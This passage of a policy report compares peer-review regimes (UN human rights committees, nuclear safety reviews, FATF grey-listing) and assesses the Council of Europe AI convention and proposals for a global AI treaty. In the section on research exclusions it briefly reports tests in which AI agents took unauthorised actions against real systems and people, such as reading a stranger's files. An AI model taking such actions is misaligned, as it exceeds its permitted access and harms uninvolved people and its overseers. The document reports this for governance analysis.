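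Timing is also a problem, because only countries that joined fairly early could complete three or more reviews by 2014, and several early members, such as Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, were leaving military rule in those years. The study controls for transitions to democracy, but the slow rebuilding of courts and police forces afterwards is harder to account for. The evidence makes it more likely than not that repeated review helps somewhat, but the exact figure deserves little confidence.

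### From Geneva to a courtroom

In their 2020 article, Creamer and Simmons set out four ways in which review might improve conduct, using evidence from four treaties. They looked for signs that the conditions for each were present but did not test whether any of the four ways caused the improvement.

The most direct evidence is for domestic mobilization, in which a review gives people inside a country new information and an occasion to use it. Creamer and Simmons searched leading newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries and found that coverage of the torture committee jumped in the year of a review and continued into the next. Politicians used the findings too. In 2004 the committee told Argentina to set up a national body to prevent torture, but little happened for eight years. After members of a related UN subcommittee visited in 2012, a senator urged colleagues to act quickly because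 the subcommittee would return. Congress passed the law creating the body that November.

The review can also affect the law through courts. When the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 against Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation, it cited 22 sets of concluding observations to help show that the right to life does not give an embryo absolute protection. In the same year, in a case about the deaths of 107 prisoners in Honduras, it ordered reparations that included changes to criminal law the UN committees had recommended. The court thus used the committees' non-binding advice in binding judgments, the same kind of hardening as in the climate and tobacco cases, except that here a regional court was available to do it.

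Creamer and Simmons also argue that officials learn from periodic review. In a review of Chile, a member of the women's rights committee suggested prosecuting human traffickers under money-laundering laws, as Argentina had begun to do. Latin American delegations often include people who could act on such advice, such as police chiefs and civil servants from the relevant ministries. Governments have also learned to collect statistics. In 1990 fewer than a tenth of the reports to the Human Rights Committee contained relevant statistics, and the share then rose considerably. But interviews by Jasper Krommendijk in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland suggested that officials in wealthy democracies were generally unwilling to learn much from the committees.

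The remaining mechanism is elite socialization, in which officials gradually adopt the committee's standards as their own, partly because they want its members' respect. Over the decades, reports to all four committees became franker and responded more fully to earlier criticism, although candor declined somewhat under two of the treaties. This fits the theory, but officials can also get better at writing reports without accepting the committee's standards.

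### Where review does little

Domestic mobilisation requires that people can safely act on what they learn. In a stable autocracy, the risk of punishment usually outweighs any benefit from organising around a UN report. Shadow reports reflect this risk. Local groups write few of them where torture is rare and more where it is a regular problem, but where it is systematic they are much more reluctant than international organisations to submit them.

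Even wide publicity may not be enough. Venezuelan newspapers published 25 articles about the country's 2014 torture review, one of the strongest responses in the sample. In 2020 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that Venezuelan security forces had committed crimes against humanity since 2014, including systematic torture. The country had no independent courts, and soon no effective legislature, to act on what the press published.

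Mexico is a less extreme case. Its legislators cited the women's rights convention more often than legislators elsewhere in the region, yet discrimination and violence against women were still a problem twenty years after ratification. Changing how thousands of police officers and employers behave takes much longer than passing a law.

Individual complaints may sometimes work where general reviews do not. Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, studied repressive governments that allow victims to petition the Human Rights Committee. After the committee ruled that a government had violated someone's rights, the most severe physical abuses declined briefly. The effect came mainly from cases in which a civil society group represented the victim and could publicise the ruling. Neither filing a petition nor a ruling that found no violation had this effect. A ruling takes about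 four years on average, so a brief improvement is a fairly small benefit after such a long wait. These governments had chosen to accept petitions, and more closed ones might not react at all.

The subject of a review also has to matter to somebody. Creamer and Simmons accept that some issues never engage a broad public. The Council of Europe's AI treaty borrows from human rights law. But a shadow report on AI would be harder to write than one on prisons, because former prisoners and their lawyers can describe prison conditions, while an outside group usually cannot inspect a company's unreleased model without help from the company or an insider.

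### Late reports and empty seats

Many governments submit their reports late or not at all. By the end of 2017, 25 of the torture convention's 162 members had never submitted a first report, and Somalia's was 26 years overdue. Another 37 had missed a later deadline. Reporting has been better under the women's rights convention, where only five of 188 members still owed a first report in 2016. Creamer and Simmons found little sign that governments were tired of reporting. Countries that had joined more treaties were more likely to report, and a lack of money and trained staff explained most of the failures.

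The committees could not keep up if every government reported on time. Across all nine treaties, they received an average of 129 reports a year by 2017, and they sometimes took more than a year to respond to one. The torture committee officially postpones some deadlines to keep its workload manageable. Late reporting therefore hides part of the funding shortage, and pressing governments to report on time would lengthen the queue unless the UN also paid for more meetings.

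The UN's human rights committees have tended to be short of money. Budget cuts nearly forced them to cancel meetings in 2019, and the committee on children's rights had already stopped following up its recommendations for lack of resources. In 2025 the United States, which is supposed to pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, withheld its contribution, and the UN cancelled some committees' autumn sessions. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned member states of the UN's "imminent financial collapse".

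In 2022 the heads of the committees agreed to hold full reviews every eight years, with a shorter follow-up in between. A fixed calendar would at least ensure that governments that never report are also reviewed. But in 2020 Creamer and Simmons had advised against an eight-year gap, because the benefit seems to come from repeated reviews. Ministers and journalists change jobs, and after eight years few of the people who made a promise in Geneva may still be in office to answer for it.

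The Universal Periodic Review had a better attendance record. Until November 2025, every government had appeared for its review except Israel, which missed its January 2013 date but took part that October. President Trump ended American participation in the Human Rights Council in February 2025, and the United States did not attend its own review that November, so the Council postponed it. At its first review, in 2010, the United States had received 507 recommendations by Cox's count, more than twice the average for the other countries reviewed that year.

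No treaty obliged the United States to attend, and the Council had no penalty to impose. Governments had all kept attending mostly because they expected each other to. Creamer and Simmons found that governments are more likely to report to the torture committee when others in their region do. If that works in reverse, each absence makes the next one easier to excuse. A review system can decay this way without anyone voting to abolish it. The gaps between reviews get longer, follow-up stops, and the governments with the worst records can stay away with little consequence.

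A committee can partly make up for a government's failure to take part by reviewing the country anyway. The Committee against Torture has begun to review countries that never sent a first report, using other sources. Local groups and newspapers still get findings they can use to press the government. But no police chief or justice official attends to hear the questions, so the committee loses its chance to persuade the people who run the prisons.

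## Peer review in nuclear safety and in money-laundering control

Nuclear regulators meet every few years to examine one another's reports, and a country that does badly faces no penalty. Finance officials run a similar review of each country's defences against money laundering, but a bad result there can make foreign banks slower or unwilling to deal with the country. Neither system can order a government to do anything. Comparing them helps show how much the effect of peer review depends on how outsiders respond to a bad result.

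### Two weeks in Vienna

The Convention on Nuclear Safety was partly a response to the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl. Governments adopted it at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in June 1994, and it entered into force in 1996. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) required ratification by 22 states, including 17 with a reactor that had already run, before it could take effect. Its duties are binding but general. A country must have a nuclear safety law, emergency plans and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, but the convention does not set details such as the height of a sea wall.

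Each party must submit a report for peer review every three years, as the British nuclear regulator, ONR (2026), explains. For the April 2026 meeting, reports were due the previous September. Other countries could send written questions until mid-December, and the answers were due in mid-March. The parties then split into seven groups, each mixing countries with large nuclear programmes and countries with none. Every country presents its report to its group and takes more questions. The group agrees on a written review by consensus, which presumably lets a country resist criticism it dislikes.

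The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) shows that specialists take this work seriously. The parties sent 5,481 written questions, about 64 for each report filed, and only 79 went unanswered. The groups recorded 164 challenges, 57 suggestions and 207 areas of good performance. Thirteen of the 98 parties filed no report and eleven did not attend, but none of these countries has a nuclear power plant. In human rights reviews, by contrast, the governments with the worst records can stay away.

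### What the reviewers missed at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was protected against waves of roughly 6 metres. Three reactors melted down. Engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The company put off acting on the estimate and showed it to the regulator only four days before the tsunami.

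Foreign reviewers could hardly have known about that calculation, but they did know how Japan regulated its plants. The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention requires an effective separation between regulation and promotion. Japan had been reporting to the other parties for over a decade. In 2007 a team of foreign experts organised by the IAEA judged the agency effectively independent and suggested only that the law make this clearer. After the accident, an investigation by Japan's parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012.

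The reviewers missed one problem because nobody reported it and another because they accepted a formal description of how the regulator worked. More frequent meetings would not have revealed either problem. A reviewer would have needed access to TEPCO's internal estimates, or a reason to doubt what Japanese officials said about their independence.

### The amendment that became a declaration

Switzerland wanted the convention to apply the safety standards for new plants to older ones, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. The parties called a one-day conference on the proposal for 9 February 2015. They could have voted, but the United States and Russia, which had many old reactors, opposed the amendment and could have declined to ratify it.

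An American official argued that ratification would distract governments from getting every country to take part in the reviews, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, thought the opposition was mainly political, because some governments would have struggled to get the change approved at home. Many also feared the cost of refitting old plants.

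The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. Under this political commitment, countries should design new plants to prevent accidents and large releases of radiation, assess existing plants regularly, and make any reasonably practicable improvements. ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* quotes Wanner calling the outcome "a success for nuclear safety worldwide". But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that Wanner told reporters the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". Both statements are defensible. The declaration kept much of the Swiss aim, but it gives no one the power to overrule an operator who calls an expensive refit impracticable.

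The European Union had already put a similar objective into a binding directive in July 2014, with national regulators and an EU court to apply it. The declaration therefore can't have led to that law.

At the 2026 meeting, the parties again said their reports showed that they were following the declaration's principles. This is weak evidence, since governments write the reports themselves. Most of the meeting's decisions concerned procedure, such as a survey on how well the reviews work. France, Japan and Canada proposed discussing which new types of reactor the convention should cover, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The parties postponed that discussion to the next cycle, which ends with a meeting in April 2029.

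The meeting also had to deal with the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces have occupied since 2022. Russia tried to report on the plant as its own. The *UK statement to the 10th review meeting* (2026) objected that only Ukraine may report on it and that a false claim of this kind could undermine the whole review. The final summary recorded that a party had lost control of an installation and left the competing statements to a separate report.

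### Reviews by other operators

American nuclear companies run a much tougher review through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. The team watches people work, interviews them and gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others.

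INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's grades into account when setting premiums. By law, American operators also share the costs of a serious accident at any reactor that exceed the owner's insurance, so a badly run plant is a financial risk to its competitors. An accident could also turn the public and regulators against the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

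Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed this outside help. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years, and the owner did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. The private warnings had little effect until the regulator acted and the directors could see the consequences of ignoring them.

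American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 2000s than in the early 1980s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and companies learned that reliable plants make more money. Nobody has convincingly separated these effects.

Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, after Chernobyl. It also sends teams of peers to conduct confidential reviews, but it works across many countries with different insurers and regulators, and governments own some of the plants. TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima plant, was a member. After the accident there, WANO reviewed plants more often and paid more attention to their design and emergency planning. It still has less leverage than INPO to get operators to act on its findings.

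### How a country gets on the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which is not a treaty body, issues non-binding recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 governments, the European Commission and eight other countries created it in 1989. It has about 40 members, but regional bodies apply the same standards in most other countries. According to FATF (2025), the whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions.

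Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) explain in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* that the FATF's review of a country, called a mutual evaluation, takes over a year. The secretariat sets the timetable at least six months before the visit, and the government starts sending in laws and other documents. A team of about five experts, including specialists in law, finance and policing, spends around ten working days in the country. The team then takes at least 27 weeks to write its report and discuss the ratings with the government. The FATF's full membership, meeting as the plenary, decides the final text.

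The report rates the country's laws against each recommendation and separately rates how well the system works. A country with too many failing grades becomes eligible for listing, but it usually gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, it agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and the plenary puts it on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list. The country leaves the list after it completes the plan and a visiting team confirms the changes.

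The FATF also keeps a black list of countries that don't cooperate. It calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for extra checks on business with Myanmar.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 places on the grey list in June. On 30 October the plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* that Vietnam stayed on the list, with a warning about its slow reforms.

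### Why banks respond

National regulators tell financial firms to pay attention to the FATF's grey list, although the FATF itself does not ask banks to carry out extra checks on customers from listed countries. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), for example, encourages firms to consider the list when they assess the risk of a customer or transaction. Banks have good reason to do so, because regulators can fine them heavily for poor controls. Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion over money-laundering and sanctions failures.

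Many banks use software that sorts countries by risk and is updated when the FATF publishes a new list. A payment that once went through automatically may then need an employee's review. Some foreign banks decide that a small country isn't worth the trouble and close the accounts its banks use for international payments. This gives local banks and their customers a reason to press their government for stricter rules. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were among those calling for reform.

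The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement". In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that it explains the rapid spread of laws against funding terrorism. About 20 countries had a strong law of this kind in 2009, and more than 100 had one in 2015.

Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries passed such laws after the FATF began its current listing process in 2010. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, she said that none of the countries later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20 percent of those never listed. After 60 months, the chance of having a strong law was almost 100 percent for listed countries and around 25 percent for unlisted ones. Listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. Those that depended heavily on cross-border banking did so fastest,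 which supports her explanation.

The FATF did not choose the listed countries at random, so the gap does not isolate its effect. These countries had the weakest laws and therefore the most to change, and their action plans specified exactly what to pass. Some would have acted eventually anyway. But some unlisted countries probably passed laws to avoid being listed, which would make the gap understate the effect. The listed countries' rise from none to nearly all in five years is hard to explain without the list, especially when unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil took longer. Few treaty bodies have comparable evidence that governments changed their laws because of a review.

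### What does a listing cost?

The best-known estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. They used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. To account for other reasons investment might fall at the time of a listing, they used a statistical method that selects the most relevant controls from a long list, which included world interest rates and a country's credit rating. They found capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was gray-listed, with declines in direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other inflows such as bank loans.

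This figure is a share of quarterly GDP, so a fall lasting one quarter would equal about 1.9 percent of annual GDP. Inflows tended to recover after the initial drop.

Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller effect in 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Banks may start to react while an evaluation is still under way, so Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a sudden change at publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Leaving the list reversed only 40 to 70 percent of the loss. Their data cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have moved through informal transfers or cryptocurrency.

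Other researchers doubt that there is a general effect. Morse found that listing reduced lending by foreign banks by about 14 percent, but missing data cut her sample to 656 quarterly observations. With 2,680 observations, the later researchers estimated a fall of only about 2 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found no consistent harm to other kinds of investment or to World Bank aid. Compliance specialists told them that banks check customers against many lists and buy detailed information on individual clients, so the FATF's list of countries adds little.

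Countries that rely heavily on foreign banks seem likely to suffer a modest loss, but 7.6 percent is probably too high. Governments may also be reacting to a cost they expect rather than one they have measured, so an exaggerated threat can still work if finance ministers believe it. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes businesses and campaigners using the threat of economic harm to push governments towards reform, and governments using it to weaken opposition to new laws.

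### Good laws and bad banks

Passing a law against money laundering is easier than enforcing it. *Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi 2024) notes that about 96 percent of states fully or largely meet the FATF's standard on criminalizing money laundering. Yet leaked records show that HSBC's Swiss bank helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and field experiments have found that banks often fail to check customers properly, with banks in wealthy countries among the worst. As Downs and colleagues would expect, we can learn little from high compliance with an easy requirement.

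The FATF has tried to discourage box-ticking by rating results as well as laws. In the evaluation round that began in 2025, it puts more weight on results and gives each country a roadmap with deadlines, according to FATF (2026). But nobody has a good measure of how much money criminals launder, so evaluators rely on partial signs, such as how much criminal money a government seizes. Morse offers strong evidence about legislation but much less about crime.

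The burden also falls unevenly. Morse said Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now often have one, although other kinds of stricter banking rules contributed. For a while, no foreign bank would deal with Vanuatu or Nauru. People who send money to relatives in poor countries may pay more because of failings in a government they didn't choose. A small island with little financial crime has to adopt much the same rules as a financial centre, even though it may have better uses for its few trained officials.

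Powerful countries get gentler treatment. In its 2016 evaluation, the United States failed the standard on identifying who really owns a company, but it did not go on the grey list, and if it had, banks could hardly have stopped dealing in dollars. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* warns that member governments are politicising the lists, which could make banks trust the lists less.

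### Who acts on a bad review

The nuclear reviewers in Vienna report their findings to the government they examined, and usually nobody else has a reason to act on them. A bank that reads the grey list, by contrast, may delay a payment the same day. Whether others have a reason to act on the findings matters more than whether the findings are public. INPO's grades are secret, but insurers and fellow operators can use them, whereas many national nuclear safety reports are public and have no consequences for the governments that wrote them.

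The outsiders often rely on binding law themselves. Banks fear their regulators, INPO had the NRC's authority behind it at Peach Bottom, and port authorities enforced the tanker rules. A non-binding finding changes behavior most when someone with money or legal power acts on it. Insurers, cloud providers or large customers might do this for AI.

However, the comparison probably overstates what outsiders can achieve. A parliament can pass a terrorist-financing law in a few months at little cost, while refitting an old reactor is slow and expensive. The countries that blocked the Swiss amendment were also much more powerful than most of those on the grey list, so pressure from banks might not have moved them either.

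A body that relies on outsiders to punish countries also gives up control over the punishment. The FATF has urged banks to judge individual risks instead of abandoning whole countries, but it can't make them lend. The plenary can take a country off the list once its government finishes its reforms, but the foreign banks that left may never come back.

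## The Council of Europe's AI convention and proposals for a wider one

On 5 September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in Vilnius. It is the only binding international treaty on AI, but it is not in force yet. It gives its parties general duties, a conference and a reporting system. It has no visiting inspectors like those of the FATF, and banks and insurers have little reason to act on anything its conference might find.

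### General duties

Most articles require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards goals such as human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy or reliable systems. The convention creates no new human rights, and the words "or maintain" let a government rely on existing laws. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty, even guidance without legal force can count as a measure.

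A few duties are more concrete. People whose rights are significantly affected by an AI system must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the system's decisions. Each party must also have an independent body to oversee compliance.

Article 16, on managing risk, most closely resembles AI companies' own safety policies. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first release and after any significant change. A rule that companies test new models for dangerous capabilities would fit this wording, but so would a rule that they test only for bias. The article doesn't specify who does the testing, which results are unacceptable or who could stop a release.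 Parties must also assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but a government could meet that duty by considering a ban and deciding against it.

### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government must either apply the convention's principles and duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. According to the explanatory report, the other measures may be voluntary, so a government could probably comply by backing an industry code of conduct. The drafters expected governments that choose the second option to do more over time, but no article requires them to.

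The Dutch government's treaty status page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists three declarations on how the treaty will cover companies. Norway will apply the treaty's duties to them, Ukraine prefers other measures, and the EU will apply the duties through its own AI Act. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, signed without declaring which approach it would take.

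The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, regretted that the draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) reviewed the available negotiation documents and found that the level of protection had fallen during the talks. American negotiators had reportedly wanted a treaty that covered only public bodies, so the compromise may have been made to secure their signature, much as "should" was used to secure American membership in the Paris Agreement.

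### Security, defence and research

The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It still covers the civilian uses of a model that also has military uses.

The exclusion for research matters more for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", so it leaves out most training runs and the tests that follow them. According to the explanatory report, once a company releases a model, the model should in principle comply, including in how the company designed and developed it. But a model that a company uses only internally may never count as available, however capable it is.

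The exclusion has an exception for testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two AI companies described tests in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) took unauthorised action against real computer systems and people. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A test that ends with a model reading a stranger's files plausibly falls under the exception, though a company could reply that it had planned a harmless test.

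Despite the research exclusion, parties must also tell each other, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that have come up in research or in the private sector. This could be the convention's most useful duty for frontier AI, but governments can share only what the companies have told them.

### A conference with few powers

Each party must report to the COP within two years of joining and periodically after that, in a format the COP decides. The report has to cover what the government did about private companies as well as public bodies, so a government that relies on voluntary measures will at least have to describe them. Unlike the torture convention, the AI convention has no committee of independent experts to examine the reports. The COP can suggest to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body, ways to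 obtain outside expertise.

The COP can hold public hearings, help settle disputes and recommend how parties should interpret and apply the treaty. It has no fixed meeting schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General calls a meeting when one is necessary, or when the Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties asks for it. The COP must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

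Amending the convention is harder than issuing a recommendation. The Committee of Ministers must approve the text, and then every party must accept it, so one government can block a change that all the others want. Under the ozone protocol, by contrast, two thirds of the parties can tighten a limit for everyone. Updates can also take years. Governments opened a modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection convention for signature in 2018, and seven years later it still lacked the 38 ratifications it needed.

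### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention had 21 signatures by September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Fifteen are from Council of Europe members, five are from other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and one is from the EU. On 15 May 2026, the EU became the first to ratify the convention (Council of Europe, 2026). As of 23 October, the Treaty Database showed no other ratifications.

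The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so it counts towards the five but not the three. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the fifteen Council of Europe members that have signed, such as the UK, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. The treaty would then take at least another three months to enter into force. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the earliest possible date would be 1 February 2027.

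Several websites nonetheless report that the treaty is already in force. An August 2025 update to Werner's (2024) *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* gives a start date of 1 November 2025 and lists the UK, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The UK and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed on its own behalf.

Two years is not unusually slow for the Council of Europe. Its data protection convention opened for signature in 1981 and entered into force in 1985, and its cybercrime convention opened in 2001 and entered into force in 2004. Both later gained many members from outside Europe, and the United States joined the cybercrime convention. If the AI convention follows the same path, it could be widely adopted in the 2030s. Its first national reports may not be due until 2029.

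The AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and all five can come from states without a frontier AI company. But the nuclear safety convention and the ozone protocol could not take effect without countries that mattered to the problem. The AI convention's low threshold makes it easier to bring into force but less likely to make a difference. China, which took no part in the negotiations, can join only if the Committee of Ministers invites it and every existing party agrees.

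### What would change for a frontier developer?

Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks. Their sample leaves out the United States and China. They also examined the convention and found no duty aimed at general-purpose models. Its text mentions neither loss of human control over AI nor the use of AI to help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the convention, but this gave them no specific duty concerning the companies that build such models.

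Frontier developers still fall within the treaty's scope, because a general duty to manage AI's risks to human rights covers risks to life from a general-purpose model, just as a general law against fraud covers fraud by email. The study was designed to find rules that single out these models, so it excluded most general rules. But a general duty lets each government decide whether to regulate model developers, and few have. Only 22 percent of the provisions in the study were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample had a binding rule that required developers to evaluate their models.

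The EU already had such rules before it joined the convention. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since the EU will carry out the convention through that act, ratifying it changed nothing for a company that sells a model in Europe. The treaty might make the act a little harder to weaken later. However, the EU can amend its declaration, and it has already removed the European Commission's power to give AI codes of practice general validity, according to Schwab and colleagues.

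The convention could add more in the UK or Japan, which have no law of this kind, but both could probably comply through their existing voluntary arrangements. The United States could do the same. It could also ratify under a federal clause, which would require the federal government only to encourage states such as California to apply it. California's 2025 law on frontier models is stricter than anything in the convention.

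### Could the conference fill the gap?

The convention's defenders can reply that a framework is meant to start vague. The signatories say in the preamble that they expect "further instruments" on specific issues, and the COP may recommend interpretations without amending the convention. It could advise, for example, that testing under Article 16 should cover loss of control and help with weapons, because both threaten the right to life.

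There are good precedents for non-binding guidance from treaty bodies. The guidelines adopted by the tobacco convention's Conference of the Parties went well beyond the treaty's text and helped Uruguay win its case against Philip Morris. The cybercrime convention's committee has issued notes that apply a 2001 text to later problems such as ransomware. In Europe, the European Court of Human Rights could give such guidance legal weight. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), it held that it may interpret the European Convention on Human Rights using non-binding standards and other treaties, even treaties that the government in the case has not ratified. Its judgments bind all 46 members of the Council of Europe. But the court hears complaints against governments rather than companies, usually after the harm has happened, and a case can take years.

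A protocol could go further than the convention, and one government could not block it because it would bind only the states that joined. But some of the governments whose companies matter most wanted a choice over how to treat private companies, and a protocol without them would mainly affect firms that sell in Europe. Matz-Lück's warning about deadlock applies here.

### Proposals for a global convention

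Villalobos and Maas propose a convention open to all countries. They worry that the United States and its allies could agree on a treaty about model safety while China leads a rival treaty, with more emphasis on sharing AI's benefits, among developing countries that feel left out. A single framework could cover both safety and benefit-sharing. It would also suit a technology whose effects are hard to foresee.

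The drawback of agreeing on a framework convention first and adding protocols later is delay. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention did, and the first protocol to the biodiversity convention took ten. The ozone protocol entered into force four months after its convention, but negotiators had begun work on it before the convention was in force.

Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would cover AI broadly but set detailed duties wherever states already agree, including bans on the most dangerous systems. It would list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. A basic verification system would start at once, and the COP could develop it without a new protocol. Countries that did not meet the treaty's standards could lose access to other members' markets or to some of the benefits of AI.

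Downs and colleagues would object that, where states already agree, firm duties would mostly commit them to what they meant to do anyway. The agreement may also be weaker than it looks. One possible ban would cover highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, but AI companies have since invested heavily in agents that do this. A duty to negotiate is weak too. The nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have been obliged to pursue disarmament talks since 1970, and they still have their weapons. The link to market access is the most promising part, because the ozone protocol's trade restrictions gave countries a reason to join and stay in.

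The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published a more detailed plan, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024). It proposes a short convention with three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks and making decisions in a way the world can accept as legitimate. To save time, the convention would create little more than a conference of the parties (COP). A protocol on safety would follow as soon as possible, starting with a core group of states and eventually covering all states.

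The protocol would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems with negligible global risk would need no international rules. At the second level, developers, users and providers of computing power would need a national licence that met common standards. Only an international laboratory could build systems at the third level, so that companies and countries would not cut corners in a race to build them. Nobody could build systems at the fourth level until someone found a way to make them safe. A scientific commission would assess the risks, a political council would set the thresholds, an agency would monitor compliance and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

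Almost all of this plan's force is in the protocol, so the framework is useful only if it gets governments to the protocol sooner. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for measuring a model's risk are still at an early stage, and that they do not know how to persuade states to join institutions that could restrict their own AI industries. Also, because the top categories have to apply before anyone builds the system, regulators would have to predict what a model will be able to do, probably from the computing power its training will use.

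A group at the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based body, has proposed a framework centred on the UN, and the UN Secretary-General has since called for a global framework of some kind. Unlike the Council of Europe's convention, a UN process would include China and most developing countries from the start. It would also include many governments with little influence over frontier AI, and if it worked by consensus, each of them could hold up a decision.

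### Starting with binding limits

Some researchers would skip the framework and negotiate limits directly. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a conditional AI safety treaty. It would require any company that wants to train a model above a set threshold of computing power to accept audits of the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable, but a company with a good safety case could continue.

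Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Inspectors would track AI chips to check compliance. The researchers concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

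The main argument for starting with limits rather than a framework is speed. AI models change within months, and a framework that takes three years to enter into force and ten more to produce a protocol may regulate the wrong technology. Reluctant governments can also use a conference of the parties to talk instead of acting. Few countries would need to agree at first, because few have frontier developers or make advanced chips.

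However, a binding treaty that the main powers refuse to join achieves less than a weak one they accept. In 1996, governments adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which could enter into force only after 44 named states ratified it. Three decades later, several of them, including the United States and China, still have not done so, although the treaty's monitoring stations have been built and do detect tests. Fixed thresholds can also go out of date, because better methods let companies train equally capable models with less computing power.

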